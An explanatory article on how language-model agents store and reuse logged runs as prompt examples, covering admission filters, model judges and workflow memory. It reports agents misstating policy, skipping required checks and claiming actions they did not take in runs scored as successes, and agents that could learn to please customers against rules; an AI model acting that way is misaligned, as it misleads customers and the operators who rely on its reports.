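# Procedural memory in language-model agents: reusing logged runs as prompt examples

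## What an agent stores and how it reuses it

Procedural memory, in psychology, is knowledge of how to do things, such as typing or riding a bicycle. Language-model agents can have something comparable in a store of text about how earlier tasks went, which they consult when a similar task arrives. The simplest version keeps records of the agent's own past work and copies the best-matching ones into its prompt as worked examples. These examples change the agent's behaviour without changing the language model itself.

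### Agents, tool calls and runs

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text, the prompt, and continues it. It assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) given the preceding tokens, $P(w_i \mid w_{<i})$, and generates text by drawing one token at a time. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine those probabilities, and the weights stay constant while people use the model. As Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023) point out in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, models are also stateless. Nothing carries over from one call to the next, so the prompt has to include everything the model should take into account.

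An agent puts such a model in a loop. A surrounding program writes a prompt from a template, the model continues it, and the program checks the continuation for a tool call, which is a structured request to an outside program such as a search engine or a database. The surrounding program carries out the call, appends the result to the prompt and calls the model again, until the task ends or the agent reaches a step limit. A run is the ordered record of one attempt (the task, the agent's steps, the tool results and the outcome). Many papers call it a "trajectory" or "trace".

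Take an invented customer-service agent for an online shop. It has three tools: `look_up_order` returns what a customer bought and when it arrived, `check_policy` returns the shop's rule for a given situation, and `issue_refund` pays the money back. A customer writes that the kettle in order 4471 arrived cracked and asks for a refund. The log of the run could look like this:

| Step | Agent's reasoning | Tool call | Result |
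|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I need the price and the delivery date | `look_up_order(4471)` | Kettle, €38, delivered 6 days ago |
| 2 | This is a damage claim, so find the rule | `check_policy("damaged on arrival")` | Full refund within 30 days; photo required above €50 |
| 3 | Inside 30 days and below €50 | `issue_refund(4471, 38)` | Refund accepted |

At the end, a person or program marks the run as a success. Most agents then lose all of it. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) calls the usual arrangement episodic, meaning that the agent receives a task, works on it, answers and resets. This makes safety simpler, because a designer only has to check that the current prompt is clean and that the agent has permission for the current tool calls. Those checks are not enough for an agent that reads its own old records, because text it wrote last month can influence a refund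 today, or even seem to authorize it.

### From a logged run to a worked example

Suppose the shop keeps the kettle run. A week later another customer reports that the lamp in order 5102 has a broken switch. Before the model sees the request, the surrounding program searches the log, finds the kettle run and builds this prompt:

```
You handle refund requests for an online shop.
Tools: look_up_order, check_policy, issue_refund

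A similar request that ended successfully
  Request: order 4471, kettle arrived cracked, wants money back
  look_up_order(4471) -> kettle, 38 euros, delivered 6 days ago
  check_policy("damaged on arrival") -> full refund within 30 days;
      photo required above 50 euros
  issue_refund(4471, 38) -> accepted

Current request
  Order 5102, lamp has a broken switch, wants money back
  Next step:
```

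A prompt that contains worked examples is a few-shot prompt. The layout above resembles the templates in *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian, 2025), which contain a role, a list of possible actions, examples "from episodes that successfully achieved similar goals", and then the current goal with the steps so far. The paper uses the same templates on three quite different benchmarks, so nearly all of the agent's task-specific knowledge was in the examples.

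The lamp costs €64, so although the kettle run shows the right order of calls and contains the right rule, the agent should not copy its third step. It should ask for a photo first.

An example changes an agent's behaviour partly because a language model computes the probability of a continuation given the preceding text, so different preceding text gives different probabilities. After an example in which `check_policy` comes between the lookup and the refund, a continuation in the same order becomes more likely. Sumers and colleagues describe this as rewriting a string. The question Q becomes Q₁A₁Q₂A₂Q, two solved questions followed by the open one, and the model adds the missing A. Researchers call the effect in-context learning. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that it happens while the model is answering, leaves the weights unchanged, and works when the model already has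 enough knowledge to generalise from a few cases.

Less is known about how the examples work inside the model. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, call the mechanisms "still largely unknown" and offer a partial account. They studied the transformer block, which most language models repeat many times. In each block, a self-attention layer combines information from different places in the text and feeds the result to a small conventional neural network. They showed that running the block with examples in the prompt gives the same output as running it without them but with a small, structurally simple ("low-rank") change to that network's weights. On this view, the examples act a little like a training step that lasts only as long as the prompt does.

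In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), one unaltered model solved 40.8% of test problems from the bare prompt and 67.4% when the prompt included sixteen worked solutions. A short trigger phrase with no solutions raised the score to 59.0%, roughly two thirds of the same gain, so the solutions seem to have partly switched on a way of working that the model already had. More of the refund agent's gain would probably come from the example itself. A plain instruction could remind the model to consult the policy, but the kettle run also supplies the exact wording that this shop's policy tool accepts, which the model could hardly have learned in training.

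### Which kind of memory is a stored run?

The usual vocabulary comes from Sumers and colleagues, whose framework goes by the name CoALA. They separate working memory, which holds what the agent is dealing with at the moment, from three long-term kinds:

- Episodic memory stores experience from earlier work. In the shop that would be the kettle run.
- Semantic memory stores knowledge about the world and about the agent itself, such as the fact that the refund window is 30 days.
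- Procedural memory determines how the agent acts. CoALA puts two things here: the model's weights, which hold know-how implicitly, and the agent's program code.

The scheme is borrowed from earlier work. Soar, a much older architecture for artificial agents, kept if-then rules for action in one memory, facts in another and sequences of past behaviour in a third, and psychologists had separated episodic from semantic memory before that. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) calls CoALA the standard reference for agent memory but faults it for distinguishing facts from experiences without giving them different rules for updating or decay. This matters in practice. If the shop shortens its refund window to 14 days, someone should overwrite the old fact. The record of the kettle run is still accurate, but it is now a misleading example because its second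 step states the old rule.

Definitions differ on whether stored runs count as procedural memory. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, call them episodic memory and reserve "procedural" for rules and guidelines. Fang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Memp*, build what they call procedural memory from runs, and one format they test keeps the complete run word for word. The same log could therefore be episodic under the first definition and procedural under the second. Leung, Shen and Ye (2026), in *Procedural Memory for Language Agents*, argue that a raw record of what an agent did is not yet knowledge of what to do in a new situation. They consider a workflow extracted from several records a boundary case, but count it as procedural because of its function. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) also defines procedural memory by function,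 as long-term memory for how to perform tasks, which is broad enough to include workflows and written "skills" that agents can share.

Labelling a stored run "episodic" can hide a risk. Sumers and colleagues warn that letting an agent write to its procedural memory is significantly riskier than letting it write to the other two kinds, since it can easily introduce bugs or allow the agent to subvert its designers' intentions. They had code and weights in mind, so the warning doesn't cover a run labelled "episodic", although a run placed in the prompt as a pattern to follow can steer the agent much as a written rule would. It therefore seems better to classify memory by its function. In this broad sense, procedural memory is any text outside the weights that an agent retrieves to do a task. It includes raw runs and lessons, which are rules or summaries that a model writes from runs. A central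 design question, according to *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026), is whether to keep only the runs or the lessons too.

### The loop in notation

Let $M_t$ be the store at the moment when task $q_t$ arrives, and let $\theta$ stand for the model's weights. One turn of the loop is then

$$E_t = R(q_t, M_t)$$

$$\tau_t \sim p_\theta(\tau \mid q_t, E_t)$$

$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t, q_t, \tau_t, r_t)$$

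The retrieval function $R$ picks a few stored items $E_t$ that suit the task. The run $\tau_t$ is sampled from the probability distribution over runs that the model produces when its prompt contains the task and those items, and tools answer its calls. The judgement $r_t$ is the run's grade, in the simplest case 1 for success and 0 for failure. The update $U$ turns the old store into the new one by adding the run or ignoring it, and sometimes by deleting or rewriting older entries. The weights $\theta$ have no index $t$ because they stay fixed across tasks, so any improvement has to come through $M$.

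Published systems fill in the symbols in different ways. Xiong and colleagues store pairs of a task and its execution, retrieve the $K$ pairs whose tasks most resemble the new one, and add a run only if an evaluator returns 1. Their $K$ was four for an agent that answers questions about health records, three for one that detects network attacks and one for a driving agent. To measure resemblance, a separate model turns each task description into a list of numbers, its embedding $\phi(q)$, and the system compares two embeddings by the cosine of the angle between them:

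$$S(q, q_i) = \frac{\phi(q)\cdot\phi(q_i)}{\lVert\phi(q)\rVert\,\lVert\phi(q_i)\rVert}$$

A value near 1 means that the embedding model gives the two descriptions similar embeddings, which usually means that the tasks are alike. Fang and colleagues use the same measure and write the update explicitly as a mixture of adding, deleting and revising. Sarukkai and colleagues apply $R$ again at every decision, so their agent's prompt may contain one past run while it plans and part of another when it picks its third action.

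An agent's stored runs influence its new runs, which are then added to the store, so early luck can have lasting effects. Sarukkai and colleagues repeated an identical procedure five times on InterCode-SQL, a benchmark of database queries, and the five resulting stores differed noticeably in how well they supported new tasks. Chance variation in the model's output had made the first runs differ, and later runs amplified those differences.

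### The data flywheel and what it assumes

Engineers call this loop a data flywheel. Better runs supply better examples, which improve later runs, so the agent improves through use. Sarukkai and colleagues describe their method as a positive feedback loop of this kind. They tested an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on ALFWorld, a simulated household in which the agent acts through text commands. Storing successful runs raised its success rate from 73% to 89%, but most of the gain came within the first quarter of the added training tasks. They attribute the slowdown to the growth of the store, because the agent retrieves any new example less often as the number of stored examples increases.

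The claim also depends on conditions that hold in a benchmark but may not hold in a shop. The agent needs decent examples before it has produced any of its own. Sarukkai and colleagues started their ALFWorld store with 18 examples provided by people. On Wordcraft, a game of combining elements into new ones, they also tried starting with an empty store. Even after 4,000 training tasks, that agent never caught up with one that started with a handful of human examples. They also assume that the tasks used to build the store come from the same population as later tasks. In a shop, a run about a cracked kettle may be of little help once most requests are about cancelled subscriptions.

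The system must then separate good runs from bad ones. In these benchmarks, the environment reports success or failure at the end of each run. An agent handling refunds gets no such report, and a satisfied customer is weak evidence that the refund was correct. Filtering matters a great deal. When Xiong and colleagues stored every run without checking it, two of their three agents did clearly worse than the same agents with a small fixed store.

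Reusing logged runs also requires steps that are worth repeating, which a correct verdict on the outcome doesn't guarantee. Sarukkai and colleagues found successful runs that led to failures when the agent retrieved them later. In those runs, the agent had reached the goal despite some bad decisions. Suppose the refund agent skips `check_policy` on an order that happens to qualify. The right person gets the money and the log shows a success, but an agent that sees this run as an example in later prompts learns to pay without checking the rules. This condition is probably the hardest for a shop to verify, since the outcome field is the same whether or not the agent checked the policy.

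### Ancestors of the method

Solving problems from remembered cases is an idea decades older than language models. Case-based reasoning grew out of Roger Schank's work on human memory, and its first program, Janet Kolodner's CYRUS at Yale in the early 1980s, answered questions about the travels and meetings of US Secretary of State Cyrus Vance. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, gave the field its standard cycle: retrieve a similar case, reuse its solution, revise the proposal, and retain what may be useful later. They compare it to a physician who remembers a patient from two weeks ago with the same important symptoms and works from that diagnosis. Retrieval and retention correspond to $R$ and $U$ above. The language model handles reuse, including adapting an old solution to a new problem, for which earlier systems often relied on hand-built models of their domain. Of the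 four steps, revision carries over least to the modern loop. In the 1994 cycle, a solution is tested in the real world or checked by a teacher, and repaired if it fails, before anything enters the case base; in the notation above, only the grade $r_t$ remains of this step. *Review of Case-Based Reasoning for LLM Agents* (2025) applies the four steps to current agents and notes that the field drew on models of episodic memory, which supports Xiong and colleagues' choice of label.

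The versions for language models appeared within a few months of each other in 2023. In *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), which played Minecraft, GPT-4 wrote a short program for each task and a second instance of GPT-4 checked whether it had worked. Programs that passed went into a skill library, from which the agent retrieved the five most relevant for the next task. In a new world, the library cut the average number of prompting rounds needed to make a diamond pickaxe from 36 to 19, though with only three trials per condition. *Synapse* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2023) put whole successful runs into the prompt of an agent that operates a computer, and reached an average success rate of 99.2% on 64 simple tasks with demonstrations from 48 of them. These demonstrations existed beforehand, so the agent was not reusing its own runs. The agent in *ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues,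 2023) practised on training tasks, retried after failures, and kept its own successes as examples. GPT-4 also compared the failures with the successes and wrote general insights. At test time the agent had one attempt per task, with the insights and the most similar past successes in its prompt.

### Training on the same runs instead

A team with a log of good runs could also fine-tune the model, adjusting $\theta$ until it tends to produce steps like the recorded ones without examples in the prompt. Sarukkai and colleagues tried both fine-tuning and prompting with examples on GPT-4o-mini, using the same collection of runs. Fine-tuning did better on ALFWorld (96% against 93%) and Wordcraft (74% against 69%) but worse on InterCode-SQL (79% against 82%). Differences of this size hardly settle which method is better, so the choice depends on practical considerations.

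Stored examples make every prompt longer, and the operator pays for the extra text on every call. Fine-tuning avoids that cost but requires access to the weights or to a training service. Zhao and colleagues gave this requirement as a reason against fine-tuning in 2023, along with the danger that training on a narrow set of tasks harms the model's general abilities. Text is also easy to move between models. Fang and colleagues built a memory with a stronger model and found that it also helped a weaker one. Another advantage of text is that people can read it. *Procedural Graphs* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) stores procedures as a graph rather than as runs, and keeps them outside the weights so that anyone can inspect and edit them without retraining.

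If the shop discovers that one of its stored runs broke a rule, it can delete that entry right away, whereas nobody could locate the corresponding weights in a fine-tuned model. But any runs that the agent produced while copying the bad example stay in the store, marked as successful.

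## Recording runs and judging whether they succeeded

The log must show which stored examples each run had in its prompt. Otherwise, a team that deletes a bad example can't find the runs that copied it. The log must also contain enough information for someone to judge each run, and enough text for the surrounding program to turn a good run into an example months later.

### What the log has to contain

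Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 90 studies and compared what agent logs record under five headings: execution context, inputs and results, runtime figures such as time and cost, exposed reasoning, and permissions. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) adds memory reads and writes. For the kettle run, a record that supports reuse would look roughly like this:

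| Item | In the kettle run | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The customer's request | Matching with new requests |
| Tool calls | `issue_refund(4471, 38)` and the two earlier calls, with all arguments | The steps a later prompt will show |
| Results | "Full refund within 30 days; photo required above €50" | Explains why the next step was right |
| Errors | None here; elsewhere a timeout or a rejected payment | Separates a bad decision from a broken tool |
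| Visible reasoning | "Inside 30 days and below €50" | Helps a reviewer |
| Messages | What the agent told the customer | Comparing promises with actions |
| Versions | Model, agent program, tools and refund policy on that day | Spotting outdated examples |
| Retrieved items | Identifiers of the examples in the prompt | Tracing copies of a bad run |
| Outcome | Success, and who or what decided so | Admission to the store |

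*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for audit logs, also separates the call the model proposed from the call the program ran. The two can differ if, say, the program caps refunds at the price of the order. A log with only the proposed call would then record an attempted overpayment as part of a successful run.

Standard logging can leave out most of the useful text. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, sets common formats for software logs. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* requires the type of operation and the model provider, and expects the agent's version when available, but makes the system instructions and messages opt-in. Tool arguments can be lost with the messages. In OpenTelemetry's *LLM call examples*, the arguments of a weather query are inside the optional messages, and the separate entry for the tool's execution has only a name, an identifier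 and a type. A team that kept the defaults could have a record of which model ran and how many tokens it used, but no text to show a later agent.

### Hidden reasoning and personal data

The log contains only the reasoning that the model exposes. Some providers return only a summary of the text a model generates before it answers, and others return none of it. *Agent Flight Recorder* deliberately omits raw reasoning because it varies between models and versions, it raises privacy and intellectual-property concerns, and the provider's contract may forbid customers to log it. But as Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) note in *Beyond Task Completion*, an audit of behaviour alone cannot detect flawed inference that happens to produce the right output.

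Leaving out the agent's reasoning seems to matter little when a judge only has to decide whether a run succeeded. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) had models judge recorded runs of agents that operate smartphones. Adding the agent's reasoning to three screenshots raised the accuracy of a GPT-5-mini judge from 87.3% to 88.9% and made no difference to a Qwen judge's accuracy.

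Personal data is a more serious problem in a memory store than in an ordinary log, because text from one customer's run goes into other customers' prompts. The usual remedy is to replace names, email addresses and similar details with placeholders, as *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) does for agent conversations. In the kettle run, the price and delivery date should stay, because the third step makes no sense without them. Redacting before storage is safer than relying on later deletion. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of commercial agents with memory, found that complete deletion substantially reduced leakage but didn't always remove everything recoverable about a user.

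### Where the outcome label comes from

A programmatic test compares the final state of the environment with one specified in advance, such as a single refund of €38 on order 4471. Such tests seldom pass a failed run, but they reject successful runs that reach a result the test writers did not foresee. In *AgentRewardBench* (2025), which compared automatic verdicts on web agents with those of experts, the benchmarks' own rules passed only 55.9% of the runs that experts judged successful. The built-in checker of AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks, did much better in Wang, Gu and colleagues' data. It passed 87.2% of the successful runs, and 98.6% of the runs it passed had succeeded. A more basic problem for the shop is that somebody would have to work out the right result of each request beforehand, which is the agent's job.

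User ratings measure satisfaction. They can reveal problems that a database check misses, such as a question the agent never answered. But customers don't know the shop's rules. Someone who receives €64 they aren't entitled to will probably give five stars, and someone the agent correctly refuses probably won't. An agent that reuses its best-rated runs may therefore learn to please customers even when that breaks the shop's rules.

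Review by a person who knows the policy comes closest to what the shop wants, and researchers usually score the other methods against it. But reviewers sometimes disagree. Nine graduate students labelled the 931 runs in Wang, Gu and colleagues' benchmark, and pairs of them agreed on success or failure 88.4% of the time before discussing their disagreements. Human review is also expensive, and Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) point out in *Willful Disobedience* that a real deployment can produce thousands of runs a day. *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) simulates a cheaper arrangement in which an expert marks ten tasks when the agent starts work, though it used benchmark labels instead of a real expert.

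The remaining option is to use a language model as judge. It reads the record of a run and writes a verdict, so it measures whether the run looks successful in that record. It is cheap enough to use on every run, and most agent-memory systems that work without benchmark labels depend on it.

### How accurate are model judges?

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gave a web agent a memory of short written strategies, without using human labels. After each run, the same model that had done the task received the request, the actions, the final page and the reply, and answered "success" or "failure". On the shopping tasks of WebArena, a collection of imitation websites, the judge (Gemini 2.5 Flash) agreed with the benchmark's label in 72.7% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

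They then simulated better and worse judges by randomly flipping a fixed share of the true labels, from 10% for a judge with 90% accuracy to 50% for one with 50% accuracy. The agent's success rate was similar for judges with 70% to 90% accuracy and highest with perfect labels. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that their method is robust to errors in judging.

This result gives the shop only limited reassurance. The test used 187 tasks, so chance alone gives the success rate a standard error of nearly four percentage points, and the test could miss a moderate effect. The memory also held lessons rather than complete runs, and a misjudged run may do more harm as a template than as the source of a lesson.

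Above all, random flips are a mild kind of error, whereas real judges make the same mistakes repeatedly. Wang, Gu and colleagues collected the runs that at least four of five judging methods got wrong. With Qwen2.5-VL as the judge, there were 78 such runs, and 71 were failures that the judges accepted, often because they had overlooked a condition in the task (the *nearest* car park) or settled for a partial result. With GPT-5-mini, most of the errors went the other way, and 30 of the 48 runs were successes that the judges rejected. A judge that always overlooks the photo rule would fill the shop's store with runs that make the same mistake.

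Judges' measured accuracy has risen, as far as the studies can be compared. In *AgentRewardBench*, no judge had a precision above 70%, so at least 30% of the runs each judge accepted were failures. A year later, Wang, Gu and colleagues measured accuracies from 76% to 91% across six methods and five models. The best result, 90.9%, came from Gemini 3 Flash with a simple prompt and 48 screenshots sampled from the whole run; judges that saw only the final screenshot did 2.4 to 7.0 points worse. This study used phone tasks and *AgentRewardBench* used web tasks, so the difference isn't purely progress. Judges with higher figures usually had help that a shop cannot give them. The judge in *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026) matched human labels on 48 of 50 answers, but it was given the correct answers.

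### One label for every step

The grade $r_t$ describes a whole run, whereas a later agent copies individual steps. Reinforcement-learning researchers call the task of working out which steps deserve the credit "credit assignment". Suppose a customer asks for a refund on a toaster that arrived broken, order 4620, and the refund agent does this:

| Step | What the agent does | Is the step sound? | Label in the store |
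|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Calls `look_up_order(4602)`, another customer's order | No | Success |
| 2 | Calls `look_up_order(4620)`: toaster, €32, delivered 12 days ago | Yes | Success |
| 3 | Tells the customer that refunds are possible for 60 days, without calling `check_policy` | No, the limit is 30 | Success |
| 4 | Calls `issue_refund(4620, 32)` | Right amount, unchecked | Success |

The customer was entitled to €32 and received €32. A database test passes, and the customer is content.

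Runs like this are common in benchmarks. Cao and colleagues studied τ-bench, in which agents serve simulated airline and retail customers and the score depends on the result. They added six conditions, including that the agent's actions comply with policy, that its statements about policy and data are true, and that it has done what it claims. In retail, GPT-5's success rate fell from 79% to 58%, Kimi-K2-Thinking's from 61% to 27% and Mistral-Large-3's from 68% to 16%. Across both domains, between 27% and 78% of the runs originally scored as successes contained at least one violation. GPT-5 judged the runs, but the researchers read all 131 flagged airline runs and confirmed about 94%.

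Sharma and colleagues report an even higher share on a successor benchmark, where 48 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 58 runs with a perfect score broke a procedural rule. Many of these violations are trivial. The most common one in that model's runs, with 449 of 723 instances, was messaging the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. A shop would care more about the seven times another model, o4-mini, skipped the required identity check. Procedure checks don't replace outcome tests. The component that Sharma and colleagues compared with the benchmark flagged only 48% of the failed runs, and some database errors don't show in a transcript.

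*Hippo* (2026) describes how an unsupported success stored in memory can mislead later runs. A web agent had to list the repositories with more than 100 stars to which a user had contributed, and the correct answer was that there were none. The model that wrote the lesson had access to this answer and advised replying "N/A" if nothing exceeded the threshold. On three related tasks, the agent retrieved the lesson and replied "N/A" although suitable repositories existed, failing all eight attempts at each task. A later version hid the answer from the lesson-writing model and excluded lucky successes. Its lesson was to sort the projects by stars and verify the counts, and every attempt at the same three tasks succeeded. The two changes were made together, so it is unclear which one helped.

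One response is to judge individual steps. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) has a model decide which subgoal each step of a computer-use run serves and whether the step makes progress. *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (Fang, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) sorts successful runs by whether they were clean, were inefficient or included a recovery from an error. It also has a model trace each failure back to its origin, since a run that breaks down at step 15 may have gone wrong at step 3. If a run has no outcome label, the system infers one from the agent's own remarks about its mistakes. That would not catch the toaster run, in which the agent noticed nothing wrong at step 3. A fixed rule that rejects any run in which `issue_refund` has no earlier `check_policy` would catch it. Where a shop can write such rules, they are probably more useful than a more capable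 judge.

### How many wrong runs pass the filter

An admission filter is the test that decides whether a finished run enters memory. Suppose that 80% of the agent's runs succeed and that the filter accepts 90% of the successes and 30% of the failures. Out of 100 runs, 72 successes and 6 failures get in, so 6 of the 78 stored runs, or 7.7%, are wrong. With $p$ for the agent's success rate, $a$ for the share of successes accepted and $b$ for the share of failures accepted, the wrong share is

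$$e = \frac{(1-p)\,b}{p\,a + (1-p)\,b}$$

Changing one input at a time gives:

| Change | Wrong runs among those stored |
|---|---|
| None ($p=0.8$, $a=0.9$, $b=0.3$) | 7.7% |
| Filter accepts every success ($a=1$) | 7.0% |
| Filter accepts 10% of failures ($b=0.1$) | 2.7% |
| Filter accepts 60% of failures ($b=0.6$) | 14.3% |
| Agent succeeds half the time ($p=0.5$) | 25.0% |

A filter's designer can control how often it accepts failed runs and how often it accepts successful ones, and the first matters far more. The agent's success rate matters just as much, but the designer of the filter doesn't control it. A filter that works well on routine refunds can therefore let in many failed runs on harder requests, where the agent fails more often.

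Overall accuracy is a poor guide to how many failed runs a filter lets into the store. The filter in the first row judges 86% of runs correctly. A filter that accepts every success and 70% of failures is equally accurate, but 14.9% of the runs it stores are failures. A filter that accepts 82.5% of successes and no failures is also 86% accurate.

A stricter test for success discards more good runs, and voting among judges is a simple way to set the strictness. When Wang, Gu and colleagues accepted a run if three of six judging methods called it a success, they kept 93.3% of the successes with a precision of 90.0%. Requiring five votes raised precision to 95.1% but kept only 67.4% of the successes. If those error rates carried over to an agent that succeeds 80% of the time, the looser rule would store 77 of every 100 runs, about 3% of them failures, and the stricter rule would store 55, about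 1.4% of them failures. The stricter rule looks better for a shop with plenty of refund requests.

So far, a run has counted as right if its outcome was right. If hidden violations occur at 27%, the lowest rate in Cao and colleagues' results, and the filter misses them, then about 19 of the 72 accepted successes are also flawed. After a single pass, before any stored run has influenced a later one, roughly a third of the store would then contain something the agent should not copy.

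The shop cannot calculate $b$ from its store, so people have to check a random sample of all finished runs, including the rejected ones. Even a sample of 200 runs would contain only about 40 failures, too few to reliably distinguish a $b$ of 0.3 from one of 0.2.

### What failed runs are good for

An example run in a prompt makes the model more likely to act the same way, whether or not the run ended well. Suppose the agent once refunded €64 for a lamp without asking for a photo, and the finance team reversed the payment. If that run appears in a prompt, it shows a lookup, a policy check and an immediate refund, which is the wrong pattern for the next €64 lamp. A lesson drawn from the same run ("above €50, ask for a photo before calling `issue_refund`") puts the correct action in the prompt instead.

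The experiments mostly fit this distinction, though the effects are small. When Ouyang and colleagues added failed runs to memory, the success rate rose from 46.5% to 49.7% with their written strategies, fell from 44.4% to 42.2% with a method that extracts workflows, and rose from 40.6% to 41.7% with Synapse, which stores whole runs. On 187 tasks, these are differences of six, four and two tasks. *What Makes Agent Memory Useful for Reliable Unanswerable Question Handling?* (2026) found that shortened runs worked best on both tested models when they came only from successes. On one of the models, DeepSeek-V3.2, general principles worked best when they came only from failures.

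A failure is most informative when compared with a success at the same task. In *Remember Me, Refine Me* (2025), the agent attempts each task eight times, and a model compares the best attempt with the worst. The model looks for the earliest step that made the worst attempt go wrong and the decision that distinguishes the two attempts. A shop handles each real request once, so to make this comparison it would have to rerun requests in a test environment or pair up similar ones.

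Some failed runs offer no useful lesson. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) invented 256 recurring tasks, each with two tools of known reliability. In the scripted runs, the agent chose the more reliable tool, which failed because of a temporary fault. Eleven models each wrote lessons from such runs using ReasoningBank's instructions. A fresh session of the same model then chose a tool with the full reliability record in view. The models picked the less reliable tool in 11.6% of cases after reading the lesson, compared with 0.4% after reading an irrelevant note. The effect was clear in six models and small or absent in the other five, including Claude Opus 5.5.

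The wording of the instruction made a difference. ReasoningBank's instruction for failures is worded as though there is something to learn. When Nakayashiki added three sentences telling the writer to judge the decision by what the agent knew beforehand, the figure fell to 7.5%. It fell to 3.1% with a single instruction that covered both successes and failures and allowed the writer to answer that nothing needs to change. The shop should want that answer if, for example, the payment service times out once during a correct refund.

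## Forms of memory: full runs, excerpts, workflows and lessons

Once a run has passed the admission filter, the shop can store the whole record, store an excerpt, or have a model rewrite it as a procedure or a rule. The choice affects the length of later prompts and how well the memory fits requests that differ from the original.

### One refund written four ways

Suppose the lamp request from earlier ended well. The lamp cost €64, so the agent asked for a photo before it paid. This is the full run:

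```
Request: the lamp in order 5102 has a broken switch, wants money back
1  look_up_order(5102) -> lamp, 64 euros, delivered 3 days ago
2  check_policy("damaged on arrival") -> full refund within 30 days;
       photo required above 50 euros
3  Message: "Could you send us a photo of the switch?" -> photo received
4  issue_refund(5102, 64) -> accepted
Outcome: success
```

A short excerpt could consist of the two steps that make this run different from the kettle run:

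```
check_policy("damaged on arrival") -> full refund within 30 days;
    photo required above 50 euros
Message: "Could you send us a photo of the switch?" -> photo received
```

A workflow has variables in place of the specifics:

```
Refund an item that arrived damaged
1  look_up_order({order-id}) -> {price}, {delivery-date}
2  check_policy("damaged on arrival") -> {time-limit}, {photo-limit}
3  If {price} is above {photo-limit}, ask for a photo and wait for it
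4  If {delivery-date} is within {time-limit}, issue_refund({order-id}, {price})
```

A one-sentence lesson could be: "Ask for a photo before refunding a damaged item that costs more than €50."

| Form | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Full run | Every call, result and message, in order | Nothing from the log, but much of it is irrelevant to the next request |
| Excerpt | The exact rule and the agent's response to it | The price, which was in step 1, and so the reason for the photo |
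| Workflow | The order of the calls and the wording that the policy tool accepts | The evidence that these steps once worked |
| Lesson | The one decision that an agent might get wrong | The tool names, the 30-day limit and the origin of the €50 figure |

The two "if" conditions in the workflow are not in the run. A model has to infer them from the policy text and can get them wrong. But the workflow would still work if the shop raised the photo limit to €80, because the agent reads the limit from the policy tool each time. After that change, the lesson would be false and the full run would show an outdated rule.

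### Scripts and workflows

In *Memp*, Fang and colleagues compared full runs with summaries that they call scripts. They began with reference runs from a benchmark's training tasks. A model analysed these runs and wrote a more abstract description of the procedure. For a new task, the system retrieved the closest matches and put the stored text in the prompt. One version of the agent received full runs, another received scripts, and a third received both, an arrangement the paper calls "proceduralization". These are the success rates on ALFWorld's test tasks, in per cent:

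| Memory in the prompt | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.1 | 35.0 | 41.3 |
| Script | 56.4 | 53.6 | 61.9 |
| Full run | 74.3 | 71.8 | 69.6 |
| Both | 77.9 | 74.7 | 77.2 |

With both forms in the prompt, GPT-4o also needed fewer steps, 15.0 on average instead of 23.8. In one task, which was to heat an egg, the memory indicated roughly where the egg would be, which saved the agent nine steps and 685 tokens.

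The results were less favourable on TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which the agent plans a trip within limits such as a budget. With both forms of memory, GPT-4o's common-sense score rose from 71.9 to 79.9, but its hard-constraint score fell from 12.9 to 9.8, and to 5.5 with scripts alone. Claude's constraint score also fell, while Qwen's rose when its prompt included full runs. A refund agent could similarly follow a familiar procedure and miss the condition that makes the current request different.

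Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Workflow Memory*, look for routines that are shorter than a task. "Buy dry cat food on Amazon and deliver to my address" is unlikely to come up again, but "search for a product on Amazon" is part of many requests. Their system, AWM, can build its memory from annotated examples or from the agent's own runs. With the agent's own runs, it works as follows:

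1. The agent attempts a task, and a model judges whether it succeeded.
2. If so, a model extracts reusable sequences of at least two steps. Its instructions tell it to replace changeable details with descriptive names, so "dry cat food" becomes `{product-name}`.
3. The program stores each sequence as a separate workflow. A workflow has a description of its purpose, and each of its steps includes the state of the page, the agent's reasoning and the action.
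4. The agent has the stored workflows for that website in its prompt when it starts the next task.

Later workflows can build on earlier ones. On a map site, the agent first learned a workflow for finding a place by name, then one for getting a place's zip code that began with the same steps.

On WebArena's 812 tasks, GPT-4 with AWM succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best previously published agent without hand-written workflows had reached 23.5%. A version of that agent given the same page descriptions as AWM reached 15.0%. AWM also cut the average number of steps from 7.9 to 5.9, with about seven workflows in memory.

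The variables may have contributed little to this result. Wang, Mao and colleagues also tried a simpler method, which removed duplicate runs and invalid actions but kept the specifics. It succeeded on 35.6% of the tasks, though it needed slightly more steps. On Mind2Web, which scores each step of a web task separately, the version with variables got 45.1% of steps correct, against 43.4% for the simpler method.

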